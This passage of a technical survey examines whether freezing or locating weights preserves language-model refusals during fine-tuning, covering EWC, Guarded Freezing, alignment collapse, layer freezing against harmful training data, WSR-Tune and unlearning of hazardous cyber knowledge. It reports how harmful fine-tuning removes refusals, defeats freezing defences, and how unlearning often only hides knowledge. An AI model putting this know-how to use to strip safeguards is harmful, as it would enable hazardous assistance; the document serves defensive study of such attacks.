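The repair worked well, but this is only indirect evidence that the directions are stable. Adding weight changes along the directions restored refusals, and Zhou and colleagues infer from this that the directions survived fine-tuning. They did not measure the directions again in the fine-tuned model and compare them with the originals. A large enough weight change along the original directions could restore refusals even if the model's own safety directions had moved, much as an edit to one layer can override a fact stored in others.

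Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge the claim that such directions are separate from general abilities. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed five Llama and Qwen models the most, then trained the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers. They kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions. Models trained on mathematics became better at it, and those trained on harmful answers became more harmful, than when an equal share of the change was kept along random directions. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along those directions instead, mathematical performance fell more than with random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

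The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Zhou and colleagues take their directions from the model's outputs on harmful requests rather than from the largest weight changes. A direction can also help restore refusals even if the model uses it for other things. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues accept that safety has a low-rank structure but find its directions mixed with unrelated concepts. Stable safety directions therefore remain plausible, but directions used only for safety seem much less so.

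To test stability directly, a researcher could find the directions from each of Li and colleagues' ten datasets, before and after fine-tuning, and compare them. Ponkshe and colleagues give the overlap to expect by chance as the number of directions in the larger set divided by the number of dimensions, which is about 2.4% for 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The researcher would also need directions from harmless requests, because a layer's outputs may have the same few dominant directions whatever the prompt. If the directions from questions about drugs and fraud overlapped no more with each other than with those from questions about cookery, their stability would be little evidence about refusal.

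## Freezing weights to keep old abilities during new training

Even if every search returned the same list of weights, freezing those weights might not preserve the behaviour. A frozen neuron always computes the same function of its inputs, but those inputs come from other neurons, which further training can change.

### Frozen weights with changing inputs

Suppose neuron A multiplies its input by a weight. Neuron B subtracts 1 from A's output and treats anything below zero as zero. An engineer wants to keep a behaviour that depends on B, so the engineer freezes B's weights and trains the rest of the network on a new task. For an old-task input of 1, B's output depends on what that training does to A:

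| A's weight | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (before the new training) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

B's own weights are the same in every row. This failure differs from the one in the ten-neuron network, where the frozen neurons kept pushing towards refusal but training changed neuron 9 so that it outweighed them.

The engineer could freeze A as well, but A has inputs too, so in a deep network this soon means freezing nearly everything before B. Alternatively, the engineer could cut the connection from A to B before training starts. Changes to A then can't affect B, but B immediately loses A's contribution, which in this example reduces B's output to 0. Cutting therefore makes sense only if most of the input B relies on comes from other frozen neurons.

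### Elastic weight consolidation

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability when a network trains on a new task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a softer remedy than freezing, which appeared in a journal in 2017. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), every weight can still move, but a penalty pulls it back towards its old value like a spring. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task:

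total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × sum over weights of F × (new value − old value)²

Here λ sets how much the old task counts, and F is the weight's Fisher score:

F = average over old-task examples of (slope of the loss with respect to the weight)²

At the end of training on the old task, positive and negative slopes on different examples roughly cancel, but their squares don't. Near that point, F also approximates how sharply the old-task loss curves upwards as the weight changes.

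Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, give an example with two weights whose scores are 9 and 1. If λ is 2, moving the first weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Moving the second by 1.5 adds the same penalty. Their own method combines a Fisher penalty with several others, and it reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to safety behaviour by up to half.

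Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Holding every weight equally firmly preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second, whereas EWC let it learn the second while remembering the first. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. It learned several games with EWC but never more than one without it. Even with EWC, it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

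Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the Fisher scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on low-scoring weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the scores are informative. But noise limited to changes that should have done no damage according to the scores did as much damage as the concentrated noise, so the scores are too low for some weights.

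*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies one cause. When a model sorts inputs into categories, the slope shrinks as its probability for the right answer approaches 1. The squared gap between that probability and 1 is 0.16 at a probability of 0.6, but only 0.0001 at 0.99, which is 1,600 times smaller. The weights behind the best-learned answers can therefore get the weakest protection, a concern for anyone trying to protect a refusal that the model gives with near certainty. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the size of the loss's gradient at the model's output and proposes a correction that also works for other kinds of loss.

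### Cutting the paths into the frozen part

*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (Mobahi and Bartlett, 2026) introduced DEFT, a method that freezes whole neurons and cuts the connections into them from trainable neurons. Connections in the other direction stay, so the trainable neurons can still use the frozen ones. Mobahi and Bartlett trained small image networks to recognise 20 kinds of object, a task on which guessing would score 5%, and then trained them to read house numbers.

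| Method | Accuracy on the old task | Accuracy on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 7.52% | 94.09% |
| EWC | 6.74% | 93.94% |
| DEFT | 52.14% | 89.79% |
| Train only the output layer | 63.13% | 36.11% |

EWC did no better here than no protection. That result must depend partly on the strength of the penalty, since a strong enough one would keep most of the weights nearly unchanged, though it would also make the house numbers harder to learn.

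In September 2026, Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, proposed Guarded Freezing, which uses different scores depending on whether the engineer can cut the paths into the frozen part. If so, the score is removal-value. It starts from a neuron's capacity, a measure of how much the neuron contributes to the next layer:

capacity = (length of the neuron's vector of output weights) × √(average of its squared activation)

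removal-value = N × capacity / (E − capacity)

N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is their total capacity. In a layer of four neurons with capacities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the removal-values are 2.67, 1.71, 1 and 0.44. Within a layer, neurons rank in the same order by removal-value as by capacity, but the formula also puts neurons from different layers on a common scale.

Removal-value approximates the average effect of removing a neuron over all the orders in which the layer's neurons could be removed. DEFT follows a single order, smallest first. If four neurons all have a capacity of 1, the first three that DEFT removes get scores of 1.33, 1.5 and 2, even though they contribute equally. Removal-value gives each of them 1.33.

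Aguilar compared the scores on VGG-8, a small image network, using the same switch from objects to house numbers. With 70% of the neurons frozen, old-task accuracy over 20 trials was as follows:

| How the neurons were chosen | Paths cut | Paths open |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.69% | 6.99% |
| DEFT's score | 52.11% | 5.08% |
| Removal-value | 57.33% | 5.58% |

All six versions read house numbers with 80–82% accuracy. Removal-value beat DEFT's score by 5.2 percentage points when the paths into the chosen neurons were cut. With the paths open, both did slightly worse than choosing neurons at random, and the network lost almost all of its old ability. Cutting the paths into randomly chosen neurons also helped little, so a good choice of neurons was useful only when their inputs were protected too.

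Training the whole network at one-twentieth of the speed kept 32.56% of old-task accuracy and did equally well on house numbers. With only 40% of the neurons frozen, removal-value with the paths cut kept 18.54%. On this test, freezing beat slower training only when most of the network was frozen.

### When the paths stay open

In a transformer, frozen neurons normally take their inputs from the residual stream, which the trainable components keep changing. In Qwen3-1.7B, Aguilar measured that about 49% of the change in frozen neurons' inputs came from attention, 27% from trainable MLP neurons, and 24% from the frozen neurons themselves. Frozen neurons contribute because their outputs change when their inputs do, and frozen neurons in later layers receive those changed outputs.

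For this case, Guarded Freezing first freezes all the attention weights, then chooses single MLP weights by their drift-value:

drift-value = r² × (average of x²)

Here x is the activation that the weight multiplies, and r measures how strongly the product affects the MLP's output. Adding a small amount δ to a weight changes the product by δ × x, whatever the weight's value. The score assumes that training changes every weight by about the same amount, in independent directions. Computing the score takes one forward pass over 12 short prompts and needs no gradients.

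The weights that would matter most if removed may not be the ones that most need freezing. Suppose a weight of 0.01 multiplies an activation of 3, a weight of 2 multiplies an activation of 0.5, and r is 1 for both. Their Wanda scores (weight size times activation size, as in the previous section) are 0.03 and 1. But adding 0.1 to each weight changes the first product by 0.3 and the second by 0.05. Their drift-values are 9 and 0.25, which reverses the Wanda ranking.

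Aguilar tested the score by teaching 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, with a learning rate high enough to damage the model's old abilities. Retention was the lowest of the model's accuracies on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 0.25. Every policy that froze MLP weights froze 35.2% of them. The results are averages over nine runs.

| What was frozen | Retention | Share of the loss prevented |
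|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0% |
| Attention | 0.356 | 30% |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 0.426 | 52% |
| Attention and MLP weights chosen by Wanda | 0.458 | 62% |
| Attention and MLP weights chosen by drift-value | 0.502 | 76% |
| Attention and MLP weights chosen by Fisher score | 0.511 | 79% |

The model learned about 99% of the new facts in every case. The gap between drift-value and Fisher is too small to count as a real difference, and the same was true on five other models.

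### How much the search adds

Comparison with a random mask attributes about a third of the rise from 0.263 to 0.502 to the search. Freezing attention adds 0.093, freezing a random third of the MLP weights adds another 0.070, and choosing the MLP weights by drift-value instead of at random adds the last 0.076. In a separate test, choosing which attention heads to freeze by a score did no better than choosing them at random.

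The search may also not be specific to the weights behind the old abilities. When Aguilar computed drift-values from random tokens instead of real prompts, retention was 0.503, compared with 0.500 for real prompts in the same experiment. Drift-values therefore seem to identify weights whose changes disturb the model in general. This is convenient for an engineer who wants to preserve everything, because they don't have to define a behaviour first. But it offers little support for the idea that an engineer could freeze only the weights behind one behaviour, such as refusal.

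Aguilar found that the benefit of choosing which weights to freeze depends on how much accuracy the model still loses with attention frozen. Freezing weights chosen by drift-value recovers roughly a third of that loss beyond what freezing random weights recovers, so if the loss is below about 0.1, the gain is too small to detect reliably. Slower training can reduce the loss without any search. At half the learning rate, Qwen3-1.7B learned 99% of the facts and retained 0.405 with nothing frozen. This was 0.142 more than at the higher rate, and almost twice what the choice of weights added there. At the lower rate, choosing by drift-value added 0.028.

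Adding new neurons can preserve old abilities better. Aguilar trained DINOv3, an image model, to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. With attention and the drift-value weights frozen, its accuracy on images fell from 0.728 to 0.440, compared with 0.187 when random weights were frozen. Freezing the entire original model and training extra neurons, 10% more in each MLP, kept accuracy on images at 0.725. The enlarged model was almost as good at the new task, with 0.868 against 0.882. A developer who can use a slightly larger model may not need to search for weights to freeze.

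### Lists that go out of date

Aguilar's main tests ranked the weights once, before training. After 40 passes over the new facts, a new Fisher ranking had an overlap (IoU) with the original of 0.47 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B, meaning that between 29% and 36% of the weights on the list were replaced. The drift-value lists changed less, with overlaps of about 0.75. Two random lists of this size would have an overlap of about 0.21. Using different prompts without any training changed the Fisher list less than training did, with an overlap of 0.69.

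The shift mattered more in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in Qwen3-1.7B. After 160 passes in Qwen2.5-1.5B, drift-value retained 0.043 more than the original Fisher list, and recomputing the Fisher scores every 20 passes closed almost all of this gap. In Qwen3-1.7B, recomputing them gained only 0.013, and the two methods remained too close to separate. The 2022 proposal to freeze an agent's goals would involve far more training than 160 passes over 150 facts, so an initial list would have more time to go out of date.

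A fresh ranking also reflects the model as it is now, so if an old ability has already faded, the new scores can protect only what is left. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses a version of EWC that keeps a record of earlier tasks by adding new Fisher scores to a running total after each one. The scores still stay fixed during each task.

### Harmless updates that curve towards harm

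Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths questions, can weaken a model's refusals. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions among the weights. With 100 such directions among a million weights, an update in a random direction would have on average only 0.01% of its squared length along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out by avoiding these directions and still curve into them. Their argument has three conditions:

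- Low-rank sensitivity: The safety behaviour depends strongly on a few directions and hardly at all on the rest. The Fisher matrix, which extends Fisher scores to combinations of weights, identifies these directions.
- Initial orthogonality: The first update has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: As the weights move, the updates turn towards the sensitive directions.

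If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the weights after a short training time t have moved by

−t × g + (t²/2) × (how fast g changes as the weights move along g) + smaller terms

The second condition removes the first term along the sensitive directions. The third condition keeps the second term, so movement in those directions grows as t². The harm grows roughly as the square of that movement, so it grows roughly as t⁴.

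For example, suppose the weights x and y both start at 0, and the safety loss is y². New training moves them so that x = t and y = t². The fourth column of the table shows the damage. The last column shows a different safety loss, (y − x²)², on the same path.

| Time t | x | y | Damage if the safety loss is y² | Damage if it is (y − x²)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
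| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With y², training ten times as long causes 10,000 times as much damage, so a tester who checked at t = 0.1 would probably notice nothing. Freezing y from the start would prevent the damage, but removing only the sensitive part of the first update would not, because that update has no sensitive part.

Springer and colleagues conclude that degradation is "structurally inevitable" when the three conditions hold, but their proof doesn't establish this because it omits an error term that can be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The last column is a counterexample. At the start, both safety losses are sensitive only to y, and equally so. A fine-tuning loss of −x − 2xy + 2x³/3 produces exactly this path and meets all three conditions, yet the fine-tuning does no damage because the safe value of y moves along with x.

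In that case, freezing y would cause the damage. With y stuck at 0 and x at 0.5, the safety loss is 0.0625. A frozen weight, like the frozen neuron B, can stop working properly when the weights around it change.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives five of the results. The last column shows results from training that changed only a small adapter.

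| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Maths questions | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and in Qwen the maths questions did nearly as much damage as bad medical advice. But the adapter results for summaries and maths show no damage, which makes it hard to call the weakening unavoidable.

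For the first condition, the researchers estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated in every layer. The small sample weakens this evidence, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 sensitive directions, whatever the model. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the total weight change lies along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the harmless datasets from the risky ones with one exception, but it did not clearly track harm when they trained adapters.

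The overlap score compares the weights before and after training, so it can't show whether the path between them curved. Springer and colleagues say that measuring the curvature directly still takes too much computation. Their third condition, the most original part of the argument, is therefore untested.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides more direct evidence that which weights are most sensitive changes during training. Safety training left the Fisher scores for safety much smaller and more even than before. Harmless fine-tuning then raised them in the MLP output matrices of the last layers. Refusals dropped sharply, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. A list of important weights made before fine-tuning could therefore miss some that become important during it. But the small, even scores after safety training don't fit well with the idea that safety starts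 out in a few sharply sensitive directions.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* describes a weakness in Fisher scores that may explain part of this pattern. The slopes shrink as a model's refusals become more certain, and are tiny when it refuses with near certainty. If this explanation is right, an engineer who ranks the weights straight after safety training will get the weakest signal from the refusals that the model has learned best.

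## Freezing refusal layers against harmful training data

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model controls which weights can change, but it may not know what is in the customers' data. If some of that data pairs harmful requests with helpful answers, the model can stop refusing such requests. The company could try to prevent this by finding the layers that matter most for refusal, freezing them, and letting customers train the rest. It wouldn't have to read the data or understand how the frozen layers work.

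### Favourable results

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Shen Li and three co-authors, 2025) proposes a defence of this kind called SPPFT (Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning). It uses SafeLayer, a search covered in the section on safety weights, to choose a block of middle layers, then freezes that block during fine-tuning. The paper reports that this preserved much of the models' safety, performed similarly to full fine-tuning on the new task, and took less computation. In seminar slides on the paper, Baek lists the frozen layers as 6–12 in Llama-3-8B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini, and notes that the tests covered few models and no strong, varied jailbreaks.

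In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) froze units smaller than layers, such as neurons, from the safety-critical and mixed groups described in the section on safety weights. They then trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly, both collections of ordinary instructions, and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to harmful requests. The table shows the share GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

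| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and top 6% of mixed units frozen | Safety-critical and all mixed units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing helped in every case, and it had little effect on general ability in the two cases where Li and Kim report it. But even the stricter freeze prevented only 22% to 73% of the increase in harmful answers. It also froze most of the model, because mixed units made up about 71% of Llama 2 and safety-critical units only 1.3%.

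Li and Kim argue that it mattered which units they froze, because three methods that train only a small add-on damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. Freezing the same number of random units would be a better control, since a small add-on can still change what every layer computes.

### A less favourable result

Wei and colleagues froze the individual weights that scored highest for safety in Llama 2 7B, then trained the model on a few ordinary instructions. With ten examples and nothing frozen, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests. Freezing 67% of the weights cut this to 23%. With a hundred examples, the same freeze cut compliance only from 94% to 89%, and freezing 48% of the weights or fewer made no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

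These results conflict with Li and Kim's less than they seem to. With nothing frozen, Li and Kim's training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests from the same collection only from 0.2% to 5.3%, so their freeze had much less damage to prevent. Freezing seems to help most when training would otherwise weaken refusal only slightly. Data that directly teaches a model to comply with harmful requests should weaken it much more.

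### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested layer freezing against openly harmful data. They used six models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights. To choose which layers to freeze, they first let harmful training remove each model's refusals, then looked for the depth at which they could restore them:

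1. Run the original model and the damaged one on the same harmful request.
2. Choose a layer. At every word, replace the damaged model's residual stream after that layer with the original model's.
3. Count how often the damaged model now refuses, then try other layers.

Patching at a layer has the same effect as undoing only the damage up to that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, patching at layer 12 gave a refusal rate of at most 0.05, but patching at layer 15 gave 0.77–0.91. Patching in activations from a harmless request restored almost no refusals, so the result depended on how the original model processed harmful requests.

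Lee and colleagues defined the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching produces at least half the refusal rate that patching the last layer does. For Llama, this was about layer 17 in one set of runs and layer 15 in another. They froze layers 0 to 17, which covers both estimates.

### Freezing every layer up to that depth

They then repeated the harmful training with those layers frozen. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused and the share of its answers rated unsafe by Llama Guard, a model that checks for harmful content. The ranges cover three training runs.

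| Model | Layers frozen | Refused before training | Refused after training with the freeze | Unsafe after training with nothing frozen | Unsafe after training with the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
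| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

The freeze failed on all six models when judged by refusals. As a control, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of each network, which left refusal at 0.00–0.07. Freezing every layer except the last wasn't reliable either, since refusal still fell to 0.13 or less on four of the models, although the two OLMo models kept 0.66–0.96.

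Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT's published blocks on the four models for which they were published. Refusal fell from above 0.92 to between 0.00 and 0.19, and the published blocks did not clearly do better than equally wide blocks elsewhere. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to SPPFT's own tests using ordinary or backdoor data, though Baek's slides list harmful data too.

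### Two safety scores that disagree

The freeze looks better in the last two columns of the table. Llama Guard classified fewer answers as unsafe on every model when the chosen layers were frozen, but freezing the layers at the other end instead brought almost no improvement. With the chosen layers frozen, the share of answers across the six models that counted as safe without a standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%.

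These answers were mostly fluent, and two-thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model no longer output "I cannot help with that". It still didn't help, and instead repeated the request and added that doing this was highly illegal and unethical.

A company probably cares more about whether its model gives harmful help than whether it uses a refusal phrase, so the refusal score alone makes freezing look worse than it is. Even so, at least 23% of answers were unsafe in every run with the freeze, and about 90% were unsafe on Llama.

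### How later layers override an intact signal

Changes in the inputs to frozen neurons, the problem described in the previous section, can't explain this failure, because Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the first up to the recovery depth. Those layers therefore processed each request exactly as before.

A small example shows how the search can find the right place and the freeze can still fail. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total push from its early and later layers is above zero:

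| Model | Push from early layers | Push from later layers | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |
| After harmful training with nothing frozen | −1 | −1 | −2 | Complies |
| The same model with its early activations restored | 2 | −1 | 1 | Refuses |
| After harmful training with the early layers frozen | 2 | −3 | −1 | Complies |

The third row shows that restoring the early signal is enough to undo this particular damage. But the later layers changed by only −1 because training could also change the early ones. With the early layers frozen, training continues until the later layers outweigh them. Neuron 9 caused the same problem in the first section.

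The measurements on Llama fit this explanation. When Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on the model trained with the freeze, the recovery depth moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Some of this shift was inevitable, because the frozen layers were identical in both models and patching them changed nothing. But patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 also restored almost nothing, so changes above layer 24 were enough to stop the refusals. As they froze more layers, the total weight change fell to 0.55 times its value with nothing frozen, while the average change in each matrix that could still train rose to 1.57 times its value.

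The title's claim that the damage "relocates" has strong support in Llama but weaker support in the other five models, where the recovery depth was two to nine layers above the frozen part. In OLMo-2-7B the recovery depth was layer 18, the same as in one of the three runs with nothing frozen.

The damaged models also kept information about which requests were harmful. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations and applied it to the damaged version. These classifiers scored between 0.75 and 0.995 at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a score of 0.98 for a similar classifier on two other models after fine-tuning.

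However, in Lee and colleagues' tests, base models with no safety training distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as their safety-trained versions, scoring 0.91–0.94 against 0.95–0.98. Most of this ability therefore seems to come from the original training. Freezing the layers that hold it protects information that a model can have without refusing any requests.

### Where freezing did help

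The same defence worked much better when only a little of the data was harmful. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on mixtures of harmful examples and an ordinary task, with these refusal rates:

| Share of data that was harmful | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
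| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |

At 5%, the frozen model kept most of its refusals and still learned the ordinary task. Freezing layers at the other end hardly helped, so the search had found layers worth protecting. With small amounts of purely harmful data, the freeze also kept refusals near normal on OLMo-2-7B and preserved some of them on Tulu and Qwen. The tests on Yi and OLMo-2-13B were uninformative, because freezing either end of Yi worked about equally well and such small amounts did too little damage to OLMo-2-13B to test a defence.

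Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is accidentally a few per cent harmful, but not against anyone who can choose the percentage. The first conclusion may be too strong. Each mixture contained a hundred examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones, and freezing also worked when Llama trained on five harmful examples with no other data. This suggests that the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. A customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would have 500 harmful ones, and freezing failed at a hundred.

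### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that a company could apply after training, which removes the two largest directions from the weight change. It restored refusal to 0.76–1.00 on four models after short training. On Llama, longer but otherwise ordinary training cut the recovery to about a third of the original refusal rate. From the failures of freezing and of such repairs, they drew five checks for any defence that relies on having located a behaviour:

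1. Test it against someone who knows how it works. Both the freeze and the repair ended with no refusals in such tests.
2. Report the range over which it works. The freeze on Llama held with five harmful examples and failed by a hundred.
3. Test harmless requests too. One attempted repair raised Qwen's refusals of harmful requests to 0.98, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare it with a matched control. In the hardest tests, a repair that kept only the "safe" part of the weight change did no better than shrinking the whole change by the same amount.
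5. Give the defender a way to see when it has failed. A detector based on the pattern of weight changes caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

The fourth check is especially useful for judging automated search because it separates the effect of the search from the effect of freezing itself, as the random masks did in the previous section.

### Freezing combinations of weights

Kim, Won and colleagues argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) that safety is spread over so many individual weights that freezing a few leaves the rest open to damage. Their method, WSR-Tune, instead rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates and freezes some of those coordinates.

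Suppose a neuron has weights of 3 and 1, and harmful requests always give it the inputs (1, 1), so it outputs 3 + 1 = 4. If an engineer freezes the first weight and training changes the second to −2, the output falls to 1. The engineer could instead freeze the sum of the weights and let training change only their difference. Training could then change the weights to 5 and −1, and the output for harmful requests would still be 4. For a task with the inputs (1, 0), the output would rise from 3 to 5, so the neuron could still learn.

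WSR-Tune applies this to whole matrices:

1. Run the model on harmful requests with refusals, and record the inputs to each matrix.
2. Find the main directions of those inputs, and use them as the new coordinates for the weights.
3. Score each new coordinate by how steeply the loss on refusals changes with it, and freeze the highest-scoring ones.
4. Fine-tune the others on the customer's task.

In one test on Llama 2 7B, Kim and colleagues averaged the success rates of plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average was 53.8% after fine-tuning with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen and 18.4% with 50% frozen. With 10% of the new coordinates frozen instead, it was 14.7%.

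The new coordinates mattered less in a second test, on the chat version of the model:

| What was frozen | Harmful requests that succeeded | Accuracy on maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary weights | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| New coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Here, freezing ordinary weights provided more than four-fifths of the safety gain, and the new coordinates added a little more safety but slightly reduced accuracy. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54% of harmful requests after training with an older method that freezes safety neurons, compared with 9% after training with nothing frozen. Each method used its own learning rate, so the freezing itself may not have caused the difference.

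These tests used harmless tasks, mainly maths, so they don't show whether WSR-Tune would withstand the harmful data that defeated layer freezing. It freezes some coordinates in every layer it is applied to, including late ones, whereas the layer freeze left all the late layers free to change. But training could still change the unfrozen coordinates enough to outweigh the frozen ones.

Other recent proposals rely less on guarding a fixed set of weights. *SLDR* (2026) repairs a few selected layers after fine-tuning. *NeuronGuard* (2026) repeatedly finds and suppresses the most important safety neurons during training, so that the model has to spread refusal over more neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the known safety neurons and gradually removes them during training, so that refusal forms again in other parts of the model. It reports that attacks that switch off a small set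 of neurons then become ineffective. Withstanding further training is harder, for the same reason that layer freezing failed.

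## Hazardous knowledge: finding it after training or assigning its place during training

A company that publishes a model's weights can't stop other people from training away the model's refusals. The model would be safer if it lacked hazardous knowledge. A developer could search the trained model for the weights that hold this knowledge, then change or delete them. Or the developer could train the model so that the knowledge collects in weights chosen beforehand, then delete those.

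### What unlearning changed in 23 models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability, usually by further training. Deeb and Roger asked in 2024 whether such methods remove information from the weights or only make it harder to reach. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied the same question at the level of neurons, using public checkpoints that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

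In the usual test, a model picks A, B, C or D, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the unlearned models scored close to that. The researchers also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

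A model with no relevant knowledge would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so these 14 models probably kept much of what they were supposed to lose. Some right answers may also stand out by their wording alone, so the ideal comparison would be a model that never saw the material.

The methods examined included gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR, K-FADE and CUT. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the model gets worse at predicting the hazardous text. NPO and SimNPO are gentler relatives of it, and TAR is meant to make the forgetting withstand later fine-tuning. By comparing neurons before and after unlearning, the researchers found two main ways in which such methods lower the score:

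- Disruption: Text about cybersecurity acts like the trigger of a backdoor and scrambles the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.
- Blocking: The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and then the last layers push it down. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR worked this way. They made neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times more active, or up to several hundred times with TAR.

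Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. The other nine models may not have lost it either, because disrupted computation could also cause wrong answers on the second test. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, report a controlled Microsoft study that similarly found that models can seem to forget knowledge that can still be recovered.

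The neurons that changed most during unlearning show where the method acted. As with edited facts, the model may store the knowledge elsewhere.

### Unlearning only in located weights

A more careful approach would be to first find the weights that hold the knowledge, then change only those. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) review several attempts in *Gradient Routing*. One group fine-tuned only the components that mattered most for the task, and others deleted neurons or directions. But another study found that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the neurons behind it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is hard to find the exact part of a network behind a task after training.

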